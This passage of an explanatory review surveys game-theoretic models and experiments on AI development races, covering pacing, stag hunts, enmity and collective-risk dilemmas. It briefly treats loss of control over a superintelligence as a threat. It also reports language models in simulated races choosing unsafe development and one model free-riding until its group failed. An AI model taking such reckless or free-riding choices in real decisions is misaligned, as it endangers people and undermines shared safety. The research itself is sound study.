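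The same critical number determines whether limits on computing power would help. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. But with fewer companies than the critical number, it can also reduce the risk, because companies spend part of the extra resources on safety. A limit on chips could therefore make a race between a few companies slower but more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can lead its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to go slowly itself.

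Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one company acting alone. Following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, a common limit on the computing power all three may use for research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If only one company followed the limit, the others would slow down only partly. These figures depend heavily on the assumed starting point, so the comparison between the two policies is more useful than the percentages.

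Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its research findings immediately. In *Racing to the precipice*, public information makes the race more dangerous, but that information is about how far ahead rivals are, and teams can still overtake them. In Gan's model, companies share the discoveries themselves, so no company can get ahead. Gan accepts that real publication comes with delays, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals.

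*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* has the bleakest result. It finds that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter players from deploying their AI, because the harm is in every player's payoffs and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. This model fits a company that expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system if the company holds back.

But the cancellation fails if a team can affect the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is the value a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of it, divided by the difference in value between its own success and a disaster. If a team values its own success at 10, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −10, its enmity is 10/20, or 0.5. If it instead values a disaster at −90, its enmity falls to 10/100, or 0.1. With four teams, μ = 2 and public capabilities, that would reduce the risk from 39 to 10 percent. Teams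 therefore run a safer race if they take a disaster more seriously, even though they still want to win.

### What people could change

Some of the numbers in these models represent things that people can change. The table shows how several such changes would affect the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' four-team race, starting from μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Change | No capabilities known | All capabilities public |
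|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% |
| Merge into three teams | 33% | 53% |
| Merge into two teams | 0% | 42% |
| Halve enmity | 0% | 39% |
| Double μ | 0% | 39% |
| Merge into two teams and halve enmity | 0% | 23% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the present situation, because AI companies publish a lot about what their models can do, though they keep some systems private. No single change in that column comes close to removing the danger.

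Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. They think μ depends mostly on the technology, though researchers could favour approaches in which cutting corners gives little advantage. These steps may be difficult. Nobody has measured enmity or μ for the real AI race, so the percentages show only whether each change would raise or lower the risk, not how large the risk is.

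The model also shows why a single team may feel helpless. Suppose all four teams set their safety at 0.5, and none knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If one team raises its safety to 1 while the others do nothing, its chance of winning falls from 25 to about 8 percent, but the risk of disaster falls only from 50 to 46 percent. If all four made the same change, the risk would fall to zero, each would still have a 25 percent chance of winning, and every team would be twice as well off on average.

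So a disaster is not inevitable by Beardsley's standard, which counts what people could do together, even though each team in this race is right to think that it can do little alone. The equilibrium holds only while the number of rivals, their enmity and the rules stay the same. A government that required total safety from all four teams would remove the danger without changing the technology.

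## Models in which rivals may hold each other back

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real companies can watch each other and change speed. Whether this helps them hold each other back depends on which game they are in, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In some recent models, the same race can be either, depending on how dangerous it is and how much the rivals can see.

### Two firms that can change speed

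In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow AI development without a government making them. They wrote in September, shortly after Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm that races for two years gains two units of capability. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. During a pause, AI above the threshold stays dangerous until safety research catches up with it.

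A firm's profit is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.3 for β, one more unit of capability raises a firm's profit by about 65 percent and cuts its rival's by about 26 percent. If both firms advance by one unit, both profits rise by about 22 percent, so the firms share an interest in progress as well as in avoiding disaster.

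Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. Two firms that are level at the threshold pace by both moving at speed *g*. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at 0.3 a year. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β), or 0.1 a year, with no danger. Those profits are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5 times a year's profit at the current rate. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but a constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, so they are worth 1/(0.3 + λ − 0.2). Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

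λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Racing adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year, to the growth of profits, so it pays only if it adds less than 0.1 a year to the chance of losing them all.

### Doing better together is not yet an equilibrium

This comparison shows which outcome the two firms would choose if they could choose together, but not that they would reach it. Susan and Roberto, for example, both slack even though each would do better if both worked hard.

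Pacing lasts only if neither firm gains by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that neither does once the hazard reaches that same cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), because each firm sees the other's speed and can respond at once. If one speeds up, the other does too, before the first has a useful lead. The firm that broke away is then in an ordinary race, which it likes less than pacing.

But racing can be an equilibrium at the same hazard. Suppose the rival always races. A firm that is level or behind can't reduce the danger by slowing, because the rival's AI is above the threshold anyway. A leader at the threshold can avoid the hazard λ by pacing for a while, but it gives up progress at the rate 1 − *g*, and each unit of lost progress reduces the growth of its own profit by α. It therefore keeps racing as long as λ is no more than (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 here. The table gives the results for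 three hazards, with values in years of current profit.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.15, the firms are in something very like a stag hunt, because each does best by matching the other's choice to pace or race. At 0.30, a leader would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

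The case of 0.05 is the most troubling. Both firms prefer to race, even though a disaster would come after 20 years on average. They therefore don't have a collective-action problem, and neither would want an agreement. They count only their own lost profits, and everyone else's losses are an externality. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would pace more readily.

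In the paper's example of the middle case, a firm slightly ahead gets 0.345 by racing at once. If it slows down and its rival never does, it gets 0.340. By the same formulas, it gets 0.370 if the rival catches up and then paces too. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to pace after catching up. This is far less trust than the seven-eighths that Artemis needed, though the 17 percent figure depends on the lead being small.

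### What makes pacing easier or harder

Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, both outcomes were possible before, but now only pacing is. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as AI moves further above the threshold, some racing equilibria remain even when safety research is almost as fast as a racing firm.

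A firm's patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant. When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the worst dangers come late in a race, and patient firms give them more weight than impatient ones do.

Firms can also get too far ahead of safety research for a pause to be worthwhile. With a hazard of 0.15 and the numbers above, two firms at the same level that have already passed the threshold will pause if safety research needs less than about a year to catch up. If it needs longer, they both race, even under the pacing strategy, because pausing would mean losing growth while still facing the danger.

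This assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival is. In practice, AI companies build models and use them internally before the public hears of them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, *L*, before a new model is deployed and the rival finds out about it. A firm that races secretly for that long builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. If it keeps racing, a rival with the same top speed can never catch up.

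With the numbers above, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.11 only if the delay is less than about four months. The limit rises to about 1.8 years at a hazard of 0.15 and about 4.6 years at 0.20. At 0.25 or above, pacing is possible whatever the delay. Racing together is also always possible once firms can hide their progress.

If the delay at a hazard of 0.15 were three years, both firms would still prefer pacing together to racing together, but each would gain by secretly breaking away, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Secrecy can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger and what the firms want stay the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal research.

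In *Racing to the precipice*, knowledge of rivals' capabilities often made the race more dangerous, and teams could use it only to decide how much safety to give up. In the current model, a firm can use it to respond to a rival that breaks away, and because both firms expect such a response, neither breaks away.

### A disaster that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, often called *The Suicide Region*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In it, the finance scholar David Tan models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence first. Deploying costs *I*. With probability π, the AI is safe and the first state to deploy wins a prize, *V*. Otherwise, both states suffer a loss, *D*.

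Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10, the loss is 200, and the AI has an even chance of being safe. The state that deploys first can expect 50 − 100 − 10, or −60. If the other state gets no share of the prize, it can expect −100, so going first is better by 40. If the loss rises from 200 to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −460 and −500, but going first is still better by 40 because both states face the same expected loss from a disaster.

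Tan's "suicide region" is the range of cases in which states deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. The region grows with the size of the disaster (*D*), because a larger *D* means states expect a loss from more deployments but are no less eager to go first. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited AI accident would not slow the race by itself, even if it convinced everyone that a larger one would be terrible.

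In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race because a state can expect to survive if it decides against a first strike. The horror of nuclear war is therefore a reason only against striking. Deciding against deploying AI offers no such protection, because a rival's AI may destroy the state anyway.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the winner had to share the prize equally, neither state would gain by going first. Governments could also make a developer deposit money, which it would lose if it deployed an AI without independent safety certification. The ideal deposit is twice *D*. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the disaster were the end of the world, but a smaller deposit would still deter developers somewhat.

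### Why the two models disagree

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a rival will do if you hold back. Tan compares going first with going second, but not with a world in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to both states and so better than −60 or −100. Tan acknowledges this, and treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival's speed depends on yours.

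Tan's example can be changed so that the rival might also wait. Let *p* be the chance that the rival deploys if you wait. Waiting then brings an average loss of 100*p*, and deploying brings a loss of 60, so waiting is better if *p* is below 60 percent. If the loss is 1,000, waiting is better if *p* is below 92 percent. A larger disaster is therefore a stronger deterrent, unless the rival is certain to deploy.

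In a shorter version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the US and Chinese governments both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. If both do know the technology is unsafe, each has a strong reason to propose an agreement, but the model includes no way for them to make one.

Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma until the expected harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Beyond that point, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down even though they are already racing.

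A better defence of Tan is that some races have a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can always respond later because nobody ever wins outright. But if the first state to deploy gained permanent control, its rival could not respond, so the threat of a response would not restrain anyone. Tan thinks inspections would calm the race while both sides were far from finishing. Near the end, a state that saw its rival about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system. If so, restraint is easiest to establish well before anyone can win, and it matters a great deal whether AI has a finish line at all, which Arbel and Tokson doubt.

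### Waiting for a safer version

Rivals may still hold back in a race with a finish line. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that each want to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Their knowledge grows in steps that come at random times. At any time, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger.

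Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states. Suppose two states are level and plan to wait until one of them can deploy safely. Each expects to win half the time, so waiting is worth −*e*/2. Suppose that deploying the weaker version now gives a 55 percent chance of winning, a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 40 percent chance that nothing happens. Leaving aside the riskier version, the gain from deploying is

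0.55 × *e*/2 − 0.05 × (1 − *e*/2) = 0.3*e* − 0.05.

If enmity is below one-sixth, this is negative and both states wait. If the chance of disaster were 10 percent and the chance of winning 50 percent, they would wait at any enmity below one-third. Each is willing to wait because it has a fair chance of winning safely later. In Tan's model, a state that waits has no such chance because it has already lost.

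The model also implies that safety research could raise the total chance of disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, where one state is ahead, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that deploying the most capable version causes a disaster. When it is below about 17 percent per attempt, both states deploy that version. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 percent, it becomes possible for both to wait, which is safer still. Research that cut the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore lead both states to deploy when they would otherwise have waited.

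This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety research favours pacing, because the two papers study different improvements. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster research means that more capable AI becomes completely safe sooner. Stafford and colleagues consider an improvement that makes a dangerous system less dangerous, but not safe. This is like lowering the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which also makes racing more attractive.

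In Stafford and colleagues' model, enmity never makes the race safer, but having rivals close in capability can. They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may not cheat for fear of being caught, and those far behind give up. The runners most tempted to cheat are close enough to win by cheating but too far back to win fairly. When enmity is high, a capable state that is behind can therefore be more dangerous than one that has caught up. This complicates Aschenbrenner's hope that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the lead would have to be large enough to make China give up rather than merely frighten it.

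In this model, states' incentives can make them reckless or careful regardless of what they expect of each other. In the middle range between these cases, they refrain from the riskiest deployments only if each expects the other to refrain. Like Fudenberg and Koh, Stafford and colleagues therefore find something like a stag hunt in this range.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the best-known argument that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt. People who want the United States to race assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and determined above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

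If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a rival that understood this would have reason to attack a US project to build it before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger if the rival hadn't noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, which would be very hard. The rival might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spend time on safety.

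A project that survived all this would face two more dangers. Its makers might lose control of a system that could defeat any army, including their own country's. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to overpower their own government, so America might lose its democracy in a race meant to protect it from China.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with survival might still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too.

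Their illustration of the stag hunt is much more hopeful. Both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. The earlier example is also a stag hunt, but it requires near certainty, while this one requires very little trust, so knowing that a race is a stag hunt is little help in judging how hard cooperation would be. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of war and tyranny make racing so bad that the second example is closer to the truth, and that imperfect inspections would be enough.

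An inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to check than AI in general, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. They admit that spreading the training over many sites, or finding more efficient methods, would weaken this argument. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relied on watching data centres might therefore hold for some years and then fail, though those years could be valuable.

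### Three risks, and how seriously leaders take them

Rendall and colleagues also argue that a race would be against America's own interest, because America might lose it or provoke a war, or everybody might lose control of the AI. They add that war could start without a planned attack. Governments might let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, especially if they were falling behind. And because AI is so hard to count, each side might enter a crisis believing it was stronger.

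They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack its rival's AI project. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a country seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence won't much fear losing control of their own systems either.

That is a serious problem for the stag-hunt argument, which depends on leaders understanding the danger. Katzke and Futerman can reply that they are criticizing people who already assume that states are well informed. Someone who says that China understands superintelligence well enough to race for it can't easily add that China doesn't understand what it could do. But a government could believe that an AI could defeat an army and still doubt that its makers would lose control of it.

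### When rivals disagree about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard. Suppose instead that one thinks it is 0.15 a year and the other thinks it is 0.05. The second firm expects 6.7 from racing together and only 5 from pacing together, so it races. The first would pace with a willing partner, but against a rival that always races, it does best to race too, because its estimate is below 0.25. Only the first firm is in a stag hunt. Promises and inspections can't fix this, because the second firm isn't racing out of mistrust.

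Rendall and colleagues expect such disagreements even among people who are trying to act responsibly, and warn that the least cautious of them may decide the outcome. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects surely had no chance of building it first, but one mistaken developer among the few that did would be enough to cause the harm.

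Even rivals who agree that AI is dangerous may each think they would build it more safely than the other. In Tan's model, this gives each an extra reason to go first, equal to the difference in safety it perceives times *D*, the harm a disaster would do. If a state thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance, the extra reason is worth 20 when *D* is 200, and 100 when *D* is 1,000. The people most afraid of a disaster would then be the keenest to race. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their work this way, though Anthropic's Amodei rejects that description of his strategy.

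If the obstacle is disagreement about the danger, rivals need evidence of it more than assurances about each other. They have some reason to share that evidence, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They hope that if one state learned how to control advanced AI and published the method, others would adopt it.

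Stafford and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful about sharing safety methods, since one that only partly worked might encourage a hesitant state to deploy. Evidence that a system is dangerous is probably safer to share, because in their model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, rivals who expect a greater risk from going ahead are generally more willing to wait.

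## How people behave when placed in a race

The models in the last two sections assume that rivals work out what is best for them, or at least copy whoever is doing well, but real people may do neither. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to compete in a simplified AI race and recorded their choices. Han also worked on the evolutionary race model described earlier.

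### The rules of the experiment

The researchers found participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

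Unsafe development also paid more in each round. The table shows the payments in the experiment's currency, with the player's own first.

| | Rival: Safe | Rival: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player: Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player: Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 units each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, and reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if the winner had chosen it in every round.

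Players had a strong temptation to choose Unsafe even when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 units, while one who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99 units.

### What the players did

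Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices in the race, and measured those attitudes by having each person pick one of six gambles.

The results supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions and excludes the first round. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their choice of gamble did not predict whether they chose Unsafe. A single Unsafe choice had only a small downside, which may help explain why the higher maximum made so little difference.

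The researchers later added the group with a 10 percent maximum, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That may mean people respond to risk when the difference in risk is large enough. But South Africans made up 69 percent of this group and only 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum, so risk was not the only difference between the groups. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was not statistically significant.

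After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance. The table shows the two most important patterns. A positive number means people were more likely to choose Unsafe, and an asterisk marks a result that would be less than 5 percent likely if there were no real effect.

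| Analysis | Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | Each step ahead of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.863* | 0.106 |
| Separate effects, plus the player's first choice | 0.832* | 0.065 |
| Effects that can depend on one another | 0.640* | −0.238 |
| Effects that can depend on one another, plus the player's first choice | 0.607* | −0.296* |
| Preregistered method, with a separate baseline for each pair | 0.282 | −0.286 |

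People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Coefficients of 0.607 and 0.863 multiply the odds by about 1.8 and 2.4 respectively, raising an even chance of choosing Unsafe to between 65 and 70 percent.

The last row shows the result when the analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. The effect is smaller and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). This doesn't refute the finding, because pairs may have come to differ through players copying each other early on, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

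The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title features it. In the fourth row, being one step ahead cuts the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), so being behind raises them. The effect is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113), and it applies only right after a round in which both players chose Safe. Right after a round in which only the player chose Unsafe, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. In the first two rows, being ahead is also associated with more Unsafe choices, perhaps because people who often choose Unsafe tend to take the lead.

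If people do copy their rivals, one company's recklessness or caution could spread to others. The pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on rivals responding to each other in roughly this way.

### What the experiment cannot show

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. Unsafe development paid more in each round, and someone developing alone might have chosen it just as often. Testing this would require a comparison group with similar rewards and risks but no rivals.

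It also does not prove that a rival's choice caused the choice that followed, because each choice depended on everything that had happened before. A computer opponent that chose at random would test this better.

A setback in the experiment cost only the winner money, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and bystanders. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if others would suffer most of the harm. Finally, the players were strangers competing for £2, not executives or officials. They had no shareholders or voters to answer to and could not negotiate.

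### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with two copies of the same model in each race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

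Some models responded to the maximum risk much more than people did. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each level for five of them. The figures for people come from Fernández Domingos and Han and leave out the first round.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
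| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was more extreme, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but it did not play like a person. For people, the rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of a player's next choice. It had 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Only Claude Sonnet 5, at 51 percent, clearly resembled people in this respect.

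People also varied more than the models did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, they found all 11 among people, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. This comparison is a little unfair, because 60 records of one model are more like one person playing many times than like 60 different people. The seven models also differed greatly from one another.

Instructions affected the models' choices far more than personality affected people's. The researchers told some models that they were playing an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let such a model make its decisions in a race, whoever wrote the instructions would strongly influence how recklessly it behaved.

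GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano did not become steadily more reckless as the number of players rose from three to five. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. This is weak evidence against the theoretical models in which extra rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payments and the length of the prompts changed along with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of AI model, group size and risk.

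When given no description of an executive's character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was in the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when in the lead. This reversal may only mean that the players who chose Unsafe most often had taken the lead.

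A model may also choose badly because it gets the rules or payoffs wrong. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Stronger models would probably do better. Most of the seven were also small, cheap versions, so their choices are a poor guide to what the most capable models would do.

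### When everyone can lose

Older experiments studied the shared danger that the race experiment left out. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups would pay to prevent a loss that would hit every member. Six players each started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, they all risked losing it.

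When the risk was 90 percent, half of the groups reached the target. When it was 10 percent, none did.

When the risk of loss was 10 percent, the failures made financial sense. A player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep 36 units, whereas one who paid a fair share of 20 would keep only 20. When the risk was 90 percent, a player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only 4. Meeting the target would have left members far better off on average, but half of the groups missed it.

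At that risk, everyone paying a fair share is an equilibrium because the group would miss the target if anyone paid less. Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium, since nobody can reach 120 alone. A stag hunt also has two such equilibria, but in this game the players have conflicting interests over who pays. A player who gives less than the others in the group keeps more or loses no more than they do, whether or not the group succeeds.

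Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave this game to five language models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Four contributed roughly the fair share at every risk level from 10 to 100 percent, so they cooperated more than people but hardly responded to the risk. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Most of those four stopped or sharply cut their contributions when the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered.

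One unreliable member could make a group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, usually by contributing exactly 2 units each in every round. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced a Gemini, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups that had contributed more than they needed to by then could still reach the target.

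Huynh and colleagues also simulated what would happen if models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less. In a population of six, all playing together, this favoured Qwen, which paid least. At a 90 percent risk, groups then reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if the model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured the reliable Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 percent. Whether competition selects for selfish AI, as Hendrycks fears, therefore depends partly on which systems compete with each other.

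### Why an uncertain threshold undoes cooperation

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In work published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation survived when people were unsure how bad a catastrophe would be, but collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold for it lay. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to make cooperation collapse.

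Researchers put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody would end up owing money.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 140 and 160, and the group is about to contribute 160 chips. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €0.05 from the smaller total, for a gain of €0.95. The missing chip causes a disaster only if the threshold is between 159 and 160. That is a 5 percent chance of losing €15, or an average loss of €0.75, so the student is better off on average holding the chip back, and every other student can reason the same way.

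With a range of 145 to 155, the missing chip has a 10 percent chance of causing the disaster. The expected loss is then €1.50, so it pays to contribute. Full cooperation is an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt, when the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. With a wider range, the students are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table compares this calculation with what the groups did.

| Threshold | Expected loss from one missing chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
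|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the disaster. When the range was 140 to 160, no group had any chance, even though each student would have finished with about €32 if the group had contributed 160 chips, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed.

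The students could make non-binding proposals and pledges before they played. They kept their promises reliably when doing so was to their advantage, and much less reliably when it wasn't. That fits Farrell and Rabin's argument about cheap talk better than a simple division of people into honest and dishonest.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information halfway through the game could keep a group from failing. They had 240 people play Milinski's game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and was certain to lose 90 percent of whatever remained if the group missed the threshold. When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine out of ten groups reached it. Only half the groups in Milinski's experiment succeeded, although the expected loss was the same. One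 likely reason for the difference is that Hurlstone's players could make pledges.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240. Three in ten of these groups gave at least $120, the middle of the range. The share was four in ten among groups that learned after five rounds that the range had narrowed to $84–156, and seven in ten among those that learned it had narrowed to $108–132.

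With only ten groups of each kind, the rise from three to seven could be due to chance. The narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, which is better evidence of its effect. Even so, only two of the ten groups that received it gave the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) lists the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI as a dilemma of this kind, and notes that misinformation can increase uncertainty about a threshold. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be, or how much testing a company must skip, before a catastrophe becomes likely. Each company can therefore tell itself that one more small risk probably won't cause one. By the reasoning behind the chips, this could prevent cooperation even among companies that all want to avoid a disaster.

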